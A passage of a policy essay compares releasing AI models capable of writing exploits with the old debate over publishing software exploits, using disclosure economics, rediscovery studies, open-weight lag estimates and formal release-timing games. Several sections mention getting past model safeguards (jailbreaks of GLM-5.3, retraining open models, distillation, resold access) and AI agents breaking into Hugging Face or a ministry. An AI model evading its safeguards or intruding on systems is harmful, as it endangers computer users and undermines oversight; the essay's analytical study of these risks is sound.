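Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people find flaws. If a program has few flaws, each discovery leaves fewer to find, so discoveries slow down. If it has so many that discoveries never slow down, two people will seldom find the same one. In a US government index of vulnerabilities, he found no clear slowdown for any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries, at a pace implying that people would find about a third of the remaining flaws each year. He concluded that the data could not rule out a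 constant rate of discovery, and that without a decline there was no reason to believe disclosure reduced the total cost of intrusions.

The four systems had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, so a slow decline could easily have escaped notice. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Simon (2004) disputed another of Rescorla's assumptions, that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be the next one found. In Simon's experience, the bugs that one person finds are the ones others are likely to find too. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

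The inequality also depends on how fast people patch. If automatic updates cut the cost of Postroom's public phase from $700,000 to $100,000, the threshold for p falls from 70% to 25%. Rescorla wrote when many machines stayed vulnerable for months, so his argument was stronger then than it is now for software that updates itself.

### Whether old code runs out of flaws

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) examined fifteen versions of the operating system OpenBSD spanning seven and a half years. They separated code unchanged since the earliest version from newer code. The old code made up 61% of the lines in the latest version, and 62% of the reported flaws were already present when the study period began. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for an old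 flaw.

That is better evidence than Rescorla had, because newly written code could not hide the decline. But OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, and other projects have given mixed results. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure with age. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found no sign that the supply of flaws was running out in Mozilla's software or two Apache web servers. In two of those three projects, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell with the number of fixes, so the counts may partly measure effort.

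A falling rate of reports can also mean that people have found most of the flaws their methods can reveal. Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that decades of human review had missed. A new method can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and everyone who adopts it starts looking for them at about the same time. Rediscovery should therefore be most common soon after a better model comes out.

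### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that kept them secret. It found that outsiders had publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. It estimated that someone else found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

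The rates differ partly because they cover different kinds of flaws. A group that stockpiles exploits wants flaws that nobody else will find, and it can discard the obvious ones. Public bug reports come from large numbers of people who examine the same popular programs, often with the same tools, and many of the flaws they report are easy to find.

Both counts also miss some rediscoveries. If an intelligence agency also found one of the flaws in RAND's stockpile and kept it secret, no public record would show it. In the public data, people have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has fixed it, so the count misses more rediscoveries when a patch comes quickly. Neither study measured how often the second finder was an attacker.

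Putting these rates into Rescorla's inequality leads to very different recommendations. The following figures assume that the annual rate stays constant, the program stays in use for five years, and anyone who finds the same flaw second is an attacker.

| Annual rediscovery rate | Chance within 30 days | Chance within five years | Disclosure reduces break-in costs if private exploitation would cost at least |
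|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (private stockpile) | 0.5% | 25% | 2.9 times as much as the public phase |
| 20% (public reports, upper end) | 1.8% | 67% | half as much as the public phase |

At either rate, a second discovery in the month a vendor needs for a patch looks unlikely, which counts against Rauch's claim that others tended to find a flaw while the vendor was still working on a fix. The actual short-term chance may be higher, since second discoveries often come soon after the first. In the Android data, about 14% of flaws had a second finder within 60 days.

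### Many searchers with similar models

In 2026 the Linux kernel's maintainers began to see much more rediscovery of bugs. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, wrote that the security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (comment reproduced in Willison 2026). He said that most were correct and that every day two people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. By May, Slashdot reported, new kernel documentation included a warning that bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

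These accounts don't give a rate, because nobody has published how many of the reports were duplicates. Two benchmarks give a better idea of which flaws more than one searcher will find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheap models, five of them open-weight, could rediscover real vulnerabilities that AI had found. Together, the models found most of the vulnerabilities, but no single run did. Scanning four times instead of once added about 12 to 20 vulnerabilities per model, and using different models for the scans helped further because they didn't all miss the same vulnerabilities.

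In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran identical scans five times. Of the 158 findings that models shared with Snyk's own product, 134 (85%) turned up in all five runs. Of the models' 161 other findings, 14% turned up in all five runs and half in only one. Some of these 161 may be false alarms, and Snyk sells the product it used as the reference.

Two parties with similar models will nearly always both find the easy flaws, but whether they both find a hard one depends on how many times each tries. Suppose one run in a thousand finds the old OpenBSD flaw. A second party that also pays for a thousand runs has about a 63% chance of finding it. If 20 parties can afford only 50 runs each, the chance that at least one finds it is the same. Torvalds's remark is therefore convincing for flaws that a common tool finds on most runs, but too strong for flaws that only a large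 search will find.

The duplicates in these records all come from people who reported what they found. An attacker with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, but would not tell the kernel's maintainers. Rising duplication among researchers is a sign that p has increased. A higher p favours finding and fixing flaws quickly in Rescorla's inequality, and it also supports the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November.

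### How far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity

When a developer withholds a whole model, the nearest equivalent to rediscovery is a substitute becoming available, and the most visible substitutes are open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports Epoch AI's estimate of 16 October 2026 that these models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months.

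The estimate uses the Cyber ECI, an index that puts models' results on different cybersecurity tests onto a single scale. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The lag is the time from those two releases to the date of the estimate, which was six to seven months. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

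Epoch AI's method counts back from the day of the estimate, so the lag it measures grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, only four or five months after the closed models it resembled. That gap between releases is more useful to a developer who wants to know how long a new model will stay ahead.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier by the time between model releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. The main network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven on the network. In 2025, the institute had measured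 gaps of six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026, used three harder networks with better defences and reported that the gap had broadly held.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
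| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 4–5 months |
| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

The agreement is reassuring, though an average lag is a weak guide to any one task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a substitute as adequate only for a particular capability, so a model might replace another for finding flaws but not for a whole intrusion. Epoch AI, for example, got GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox but not Chrome. A lag measured in months can also hide a wide gap in ability. In a joint British and American test in July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi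 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and withheld it from the public. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that models with similar capabilities had arrived. But GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in October. Anthropic's decision therefore delayed an openly available equivalent by roughly four to seven months, depending on the test.

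Before GLM-5.3 came out, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could now keep such capabilities from malicious actors. That is probably right in the long run, but a five-month delay can still matter. The organisations in Kenna's 2020 study needed about that long to fix 80% of their vulnerable systems. Attackers who use the substitute will have fewer targets if defenders find and patch many flaws in that time, but the delay only postpones the attacks if defenders do little.

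### Other routes to a substitute

Attackers could get the capability without an open-weight release. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, distillation and access bought through intermediaries as other routes. An attacker needs only one of them to work. If four independent routes each had a 25% chance of succeeding within a year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 68%.

An attacker who steals the model can use it indefinitely and without monitoring. The thefts of SATAN and EternalBlue show that this danger is real. A large model is harder to copy unnoticed than a small program and needs expensive computers to run, so theft suits governments better than petty criminals. The thief may also keep the model private, in which case most attackers gain nothing.

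Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It takes many requests, which the stronger model's developer may notice. Safeguards should also make distillation less useful for learning to write exploits, because a model that refuses to write them supplies few examples. Distillation can still pass on general programming skill, which probably helps with exploits too. The distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but the original's developer can't withdraw it.

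An approved customer can resell access to a model by passing on other people's requests for a fee. The buyer never holds the model, and the developer can close the account once it notices. But the resale can continue until then, so vetting customers is important even when the model stays on the developer's servers. Fortra learned the importance of vetting with Cobalt Strike.

A rival's release matters most for the public because it reaches everyone at once. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also encountered no effective safeguards in its experiment with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks in a test by the non-profit organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's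 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

How soon attackers can get a substitute for a withheld model depends partly on what rival developers choose to do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, said it had cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. AISI's December results suggest that the model still had plenty of hacking ability. Even so, Moonshot's decision weakens the argument that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will release one. If every developer accepts that argument, each can use the others' releases to justify its own, and together they bring about the outcome they assumed was inevitable.

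### Attackers who find substitutes and attackers who wait

Whether attackers would have had the capability anyway depends on the kind of attacker. Arnold Reinhold raised this objection in a 2004 message that Rescorla (2004) quoted in his reply. Reinhold divided attackers into "ego hackers", petty criminals, and high-threat attackers such as organised criminals and hostile governments, who were probably collecting flaws for later use. For high-threat attackers, A in Rescorla's inequality could be far larger than B, because a few months of secret access to a ministry may do more damage than thousands of later break-ins at ordinary offices.

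Withholding a model may only briefly delay a government or a rich criminal group, which can pursue several substitutes at once. Opportunists mostly use what is easy to get. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, observed that they still make good money from years-old flaws, and saw no increase in their use of zero-days. He expected them to avoid extra work unless forced to do it, but to adopt AI quickly once it could carry out an entire attack. He was writing in mid-September 2026, before AI-assisted attacks rose sharply that autumn.

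The traffic that Pauley and colleagues recorded fits this division, with a few early attackers and many who waited for public code. Opportunists may have to keep waiting after a rival developer publishes its model's weights, because someone still has to turn the model into a tool that works without much effort, as Metasploit did for exploits. Epoch AI had to do a lot of costly groundwork before GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox cheaply. Opportunists won't do that work, but they may use the result if someone else shares it.

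Defenders also differ in their access to strong models. A large bank can buy access to several or ask to join an early-access programme. A volunteer who maintains a small email library may have no budget and no contact at any AI company, so she gets a strong model only when somebody releases one cheaply. Commey argues that restriction can therefore delay defenders like her longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service. But it may delay opportunistic attackers just as long, and they would be attacking the offices that use her library.

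## How far does releasing a model resemble publishing an exploit?

Whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers more than defenders depends on several factors, including whether attackers can find a substitute for it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out these factors for research in general and examines whether the lessons of software security apply to AI. In 2019, the AI developer OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November, after the harms it feared had not appeared.

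### What makes a publication help defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether attackers and defenders would obtain the knowledge anyway, and whether each could understand it well enough to use it. They also asked whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

In an invented example, 1,000 criminals read a description of the Postroom flaw. If 300 of them would have learned of it anyway, and one in ten of the other 700 can turn a description into an attack, publication creates 70 new attackers. Publishing a finished exploit that nine in ten of those 700 can use would create 630. Defenders may understand the flaw just as well but gain almost nothing if there is no patch and they can't switch off the faulty feature.

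Shevlane and Dafoe observed that people debating AI had borrowed conclusions from the debate over disclosing software flaws. The two agreed that disclosing a flaw often favours defence, but warned against assuming the same of AI research. A vendor can usually fix a program and send the fix to its customers. With GPT-2, one fear was that newspaper readers would believe convincing fakes, and no comparable update can prevent that. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted AI researchers to learn from several neighbouring fields and then develop a policy suited to AI.

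Their warning is weaker for exploit-writing systems than it was for GPT-2, because vendors can patch the programs these systems attack. But a patch for Postroom removes only one flaw, and the system can still find others. Such a system also makes whatever else researchers publish more useful to attackers. If half of the 700 criminals have a model that can turn a description into an attack, publishing the description alone creates 385 new attackers instead of 70.

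### Secrets that attackers can discover by trying

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime poster warned that loose lips sink ships. The two slogans can't both be right everywhere. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) resolved the contradiction by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

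| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

"Information sharing" covers cases such as the FBI passing intelligence to the CIA, where some people need information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A capable exploit-writing system fits this category, as does a finished exploit in the first weeks after a patch.

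An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains why secrecy tends to fail for software. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser on a path, but if he survives, he can tell his friends where it is, and the pit becomes useless. An attacker can test a copy of Postroom as often as he likes, so the vendor should expect him to find the missing check eventually. AI strengthens this argument because a thousand attempts now cost far less than when each one took an expert's time.

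Swire defended the idea on the Full-Disclosure mailing list, where the security researcher Dave Aitel criticized it. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, objected that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack": studying a program on one's own machine and breaking into somebody else's. The distinction is important, but it strengthens Swire's conclusion for software that anyone can buy, because a researcher who controls the whole machine can repeat a test unnoticed. Aitel's complaint that the theory was hard to test was more convincing. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) made the related point that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn from each attempt will make bad decisions.

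Swire's argument supports openness about a program's flaws, but not about a model's weights. Attackers can discover the Postroom flaw by testing Postroom, even if nobody publishes it. Testing a model that stays on its developer's servers won't reveal its weights, so keeping them secret can work, although distillation may copy some of the model's abilities.

Swire concluded that secrecy works best when defenders can reliably identify one another and have a chain of command to put defences in place. Disclosure does more good when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones and nobody who can order them to act. Postroom's several thousand offices fit the second description. Hosted access partly changes their situation, because a developer can answer some people and refuse others, but the developer still can't order the offices to install a patch.

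### An exploit, open weights and hosted access compared

The form of release affects almost every point of comparison between a model and an exploit.

| | Exploit for one flaw | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Unpatched copies of one program | Many programs, including future versions | The same, unless the developer blocks the request |
| What ends the danger | Customers install the patch | No single fix | No single fix, but the developer can withdraw the model |
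| What the user needs | Anything from expert skill to a target's address | Powerful computers and some skill in setting up the model | An account, and a way past any safeguards |
| Recall | Impossible once people have copies | Impossible once people have copies | Possible, except for exploits already written |
| Monitoring by the publisher | None | None | Every request |
| Uses outside security | Almost none | Many | Many |
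| Who bears the cost of a delay | Testers and writers of detection rules | Everyone with a use for the model | Mainly defenders, if the developer delays only exploit-writing |

The most obvious difference between releasing a model and publishing an exploit is the number of flaws involved. Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 flaws that its GLM models found in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A researcher with one exploit can warn one vendor and wait for its patch. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that coordinated disclosure is practically infeasible for a general attacking agent because its author has no particular vendor to warn.

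That goes slightly too far. The developer of an agent can run it on important software before release and report what it finds. But this protects only the programs the developer chose, and only against the flaws found in those runs. Next month's version of Postroom may contain new ones. As with a fuzzer, the closest equivalent to a patch is to run the model on each new version and fix what it finds before shipping. Mozilla can probably keep that up, but a vendor with two programmers probably can't. According to Happe and colleagues, Firefox received 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

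Without a fix to wait for, it is hard to choose a deadline for releasing a model. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted a researcher who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The plan looks like coordinated disclosure with a very short deadline. Even silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines in the data on patching speed, so two weeks is little time for patching. A longer deadline would have protected more people, but no deadline matches the day when "most customers have the patch". The benefit of waiting shrinks gradually,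 as defenders fix what the model can find and attackers get substitutes.

Delaying a model also affects more people than delaying an exploit. Nobody outside security misses an unpublished Postroom exploit, whereas a capable model also writes ordinary programs and answers scientific questions. Supporters of open weights also make a political argument that no one ever made for a mail-server exploit. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who said the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power. These benefits are a reason to release the model in some form, but they don't depend on its ability to write exploits. A developer that hosts its model can block exploit requests and still offer the rest, but one that publishes the weights has to remove the ability itself, which is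 much harder to do without damaging the model's other programming skills.

Hosted access has no real equivalent in the history of exploit publication. Someone who posted code to Bugtraq could not see who ran it, refuse a particular target or withdraw the code a week later. The vetted sale of Cobalt Strike comes nearest, but its customers ran their own copies, so the seller lost control as soon as one leaked. Shevlane later argued for hosted access to dangerous capabilities, calling it "structured access". Happe and colleagues note that users sometimes get past the protections and that a gatekeeper may exclude people unfairly.

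The old debate about publishing exploits still applies in full to exploits written by a hosted model. A customer who uses the model to write a Postroom exploit faces the same choice about publishing it as a researcher who wrote one by hand. The model's developer could make coordinated disclosure a condition of access, but it could close the accounts of customers who ignored that condition only after the harm was done.

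### A benchmark, a framework and a model that refuses

Some releases fall between a single exploit and a whole model, and they are a good test of the comparison.

Releasing a benchmark of exploits seems closest to ordinary exploit publication. If the benchmark includes working exploits and all the flaws have patches, releasing it amounts to publishing many n-day exploits at once, and the harm depends on how many machines still lack each patch. A benchmark that supplies only the vulnerable programs gives attackers less. If any of the flaws are unpatched, the usual argument for telling the vendor first applies. Heldt and colleagues' tests included unpatched flaws, so they published anonymised results and withheld the targets, exploit instructions, patches and records of what the agents did. They acknowledged that this makes it harder for other researchers to rerun the experiments.

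But a benchmark can also help someone build an exploit-writing system, because it supplies tasks and an automatic way to tell whether an attempt has worked. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai may have built its own, but a public benchmark would give such environments to a developer with less money. The exploit precedent doesn't cover this danger. Patching all the flaws in the benchmark wouldn't remove it, since a model can learn just as well from old flaws. So a publisher has to consider both people who might attack the listed programs and people who might use the benchmark to train a model. For old, patched flaws, the second group probably matters more.

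An agent framework is the software that lets a model run programs, read the results and try again. It can't attack anything without a model. Unlike an exploit, which becomes less useful as people patch, a framework becomes more useful as models improve. Happe and colleagues report that cochise, a framework for testing networks, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared from late 2025. Suppose a framework breaks into one test machine in 50 when its author publishes it. If newer models made it twenty times better, it would break into 20 in 50 with no change to its code.

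Happe and colleagues are reluctant to blame an author for abilities that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That is fair to someone who published in 2023. By late 2026, an author should expect better models and ask what the framework might do with them. Requiring a human to approve each step helps an honest tester avoid accidents, but it doesn't stop an intruder, who can approve each step of an attack.

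It is less clear that withholding a framework would achieve much. Someone used an open-source framework to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously, according to Happe and colleagues, but a competent programmer with an AI assistant might have written a replacement. However, Epoch AI's expensive preparations for the Firefox tests showed that such groundwork can be a serious obstacle, and sharing it removes the obstacle for everyone. The effect also depends on which models people connect to the framework. If the only good enough models are hosted, their developers can refuse requests or close accounts. That control is lost once another developer releases a good enough open-weight model, so a framework that was reasonably safe to publish can become dangerous later.

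Refusing exploit requests by default is a stronger safeguard in a hosted model than in one whose weights can be downloaded. On its own servers, a developer can support the refusals with monitoring and strengthen them when somebody finds a way around them. In downloaded weights, the refusals resemble the small faults that Nguyen Jang left in his ProxyLogon exploit. Both stop someone who wants a tool that works immediately, but one skilled person can remove them and share the altered copy. *Media Monitor* notes that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

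A model's default behaviour also needs testing, because a model may help with exploits even when its developer describes it as safeguarded. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 helped develop exploits despite its safeguards. A model that reliably refuses may still be able to build exploits. Xiao and colleagues found that Anthropic's public models could do so once the researchers switched off the safeguards, though they built fewer than Mythos Preview. Decisions about releasing open weights should therefore be based on what the model can do without safeguards, while decisions about hosted access should also consider how well the safeguards work.

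Refusals also hurt some defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted a leading American model to help investigate, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This echoes Weld Pond's complaint, since a defender lacked help that attackers with an open model already had. The incident supports giving verified defenders a model with fewer restrictions, which a developer that hosts its model can do without publishing weights. It also supports arranging that access in advance, because a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval.

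### Whether the precedent is worth using

The best argument for using the precedent is that it involves the same people and the same programs. An office that takes two months to patch will take about as long whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, and many of the attackers are still opportunists. Findings about patching and about who copies public tools should therefore carry over better than findings from biology or nuclear weapons. Some of the procedures carry over too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described Anthropic's decision to share Mythos Preview with only about 50 organisations as "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged", although the post also expressed reservations.

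The history is also a reason not to panic. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some April predictions about Mythos Preview, including one that it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights had leaked. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. People who expected SATAN to wreck the internet were similarly wrong.

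But Lambert became less confident within weeks, after a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks that people called "Black October". He largely stood by his argument but admitted that "fine" might not be the right word. His change of tone points to a weakness of the precedent, which is that a quiet month after a model's release is much weaker evidence that it was harmless than a quiet month after an exploit's publication. Attacks using a published exploit often start within days, while a model may do little harm until somebody has built good tools around it, and then do a great deal.

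The strongest argument against the precedent is that its conclusions depend on a fix, which a model doesn't have. The usual deadlines of 30, 45 or 90 days make sense because a vendor can repair the flaw in that time. Applied to a model, they suggest that release becomes safe after a wait, even if nobody has repaired anything. The precedent also encourages people to think of release as a single act, although a developer that hosts its model can change its decision every week.

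Other precedents fit some features of a model release better. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to test systems. People who studied the teaching of hacking concluded that defenders have to learn attack techniques, but recommended supervision, codes of conduct and certification. Teaching with those safeguards is more like giving vetted users access to a hosted model than like posting code. The comparison fails for open weights, because releasing them gives anyone a system that can do the work itself without tiring, and a teacher can't provide that to every stranger.

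Data from exploit publication is more useful to AI developers than its disclosure customs. A developer can use data on patching speed to estimate how many machines would be protected by delaying a model's release for three months, provided that someone is finding and fixing flaws in the meantime. It can't infer from the success of Project Zero's deadlines that three months is enough. If the model's weights will be open, the developer also has to account for the flaws it will find in programs nobody has written yet.

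## What do formal models say about when to release?

A developer that delays a model has to weigh extra protection for computer users against the drawbacks of making everyone else wait. Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a similar trade-off in setting disclosure deadlines for single flaws. Two papers tried to do the same for AI models in July 2026. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a developer chooses a release date, and an attacker and a defender then race each other. Commey compares four ways of releasing a model and asks how soon each group could get a substitute. Both papers find that giving defenders a head start can be the best policy. However, the best head start is 24 weeks in one and 1.7 years in the other, and both results depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

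### A race over unequal distances

In the game, the developer picks a delay of W weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker gets it W weeks later, when it becomes public. If W is zero, both get it on the same day. The developer can also embargo the model, so that neither side gets it during the 48 weeks of the game. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

The two sides then compete over one to three flaws, each taking one action per week. For Postroom, the defender has to find the missing check, write a patch, test it and ship it. The share of offices with the patch then grows steadily, reaching 100% after nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or he can wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Once he has an exploit, he can use it every week, and each attack does damage in proportion to the share of offices still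 unpatched.

Shipping a patch always takes one week. Every other step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model. A step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives an average time for each side. The following times use the paper's estimates for a single flaw and leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024.

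| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If the attacker and defender both have Mythos Preview, the exploit is ready three weeks before the patch, but if only the defender has it, the patch is ready before the exploit.

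Equal access became worse for the defender between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview partly because AI improved more at attack than at repair. Landolt and colleagues estimate that the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose 6.5-fold between the two models, while the chance of writing a patch rose only 3.4-fold. They attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but that explains only part of it, because the defender has the same number of steps with GPT-4o and still finishes first.

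### What a head start changes

Landolt and colleagues solved the game backwards from the last week, assuming that both sides always make their best move. Their unit of damage is the harm done by a one-week attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is negative because it counts only losses and costs, barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22. Attacks start sooner, but patching does too, which leaves fewer machines for each attack to damage.

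Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found something similar with a different model. When flaw arrivals, attacks and patching all became four times as fast, successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Because the number of flaws arriving also quadrupled, the share that attackers exploited stayed at 41%. When flaw arrivals and attacks sped up but patching did not, the share rose to 66%.

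Giving the defender a head start has a clearer benefit in Landolt and colleagues' game. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26 and the defender's welfare improves from −13.22 to −9.47. An embargo can't give the defender this advantage because it holds both sides back equally.

The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. With two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks, which improved welfare by 3.48, nearly as much as if the attacker had never caught up.

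The length of the best window depends heavily on the number of flaws and the penalty for delay. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was only 12 weeks, probably because a defender who can take one action a week needs less time to deal with one flaw. Real vendors may face hundreds. The penalty for delay was 0.05 units a week, which the researchers chose from a range where the best window was neither zero nor as long as possible. They describe the result as support for a strategy, not as a precise duration.

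They also varied the estimated chances of success at random, 150 times for each of four steps from one AI model to the next. A head start was best in 80% to 95% of these draws, and the share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The draws used one flaw, so they don't directly test the 24-week result. The loss from delay, the pace of installation and the rules of the race also stayed fixed across the draws, so the 95% is not the probability that a head start is the right policy in practice.

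### Estimates from simulated experts

Nobody has measured how often a defender with a particular AI model finishes a patch within a week. Landolt and colleagues got their estimates from five simulated experts. They had the AI model GPT-5.1 play each one, in roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and gave it benchmark results and developers' system cards. The approach imitates the Delphi method, in which human experts give estimates, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their estimates.

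Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had tested simulated expert panels before using them in the game with Landolt. Predictions from panels simulated by two leading models had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with AI agents' scores on three security benchmarks. But the ranges that the simulated experts gave contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Unlike the benchmark predictions, the game's estimates of weekly success at real patches can't be checked, because there is no record to compare them with.

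Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared simulated experts with nine human experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities, which is reassuring because the game uses probabilities, but the simulated experts predicted a lower total risk and were less uncertain, especially about very capable AI. The game's random draws relied on the spread among five copies of one AI model, so they probably covered too narrow a range. Human experts would be hard to find, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants considered people with deep knowledge of both a risk area and AI development very rare.

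The game's patching rate comes from real data but is too optimistic. The security firm Edgescan found that organisations in the software sector took about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. In the game, every machine is patched within 63 days, so the average is about half that.

### Attackers who find a substitute

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get an equally good model until the developer releases this one. Commey drops that assumption. The comparison covers four policies: controlled access, such as hosting; a defender-first window followed by public release; immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards; and immediate publication of the weights with minimal restrictions.

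Under controlled access, capable attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. Commey gives each group a yearly rate of finding one, and the average wait in years is one divided by that rate. In the paper's main example, the rate is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rates for separate routes to a substitute add together. If theft alone would take four years on average and a rival's release two years, the combined rate is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and the average wait is 16 months.

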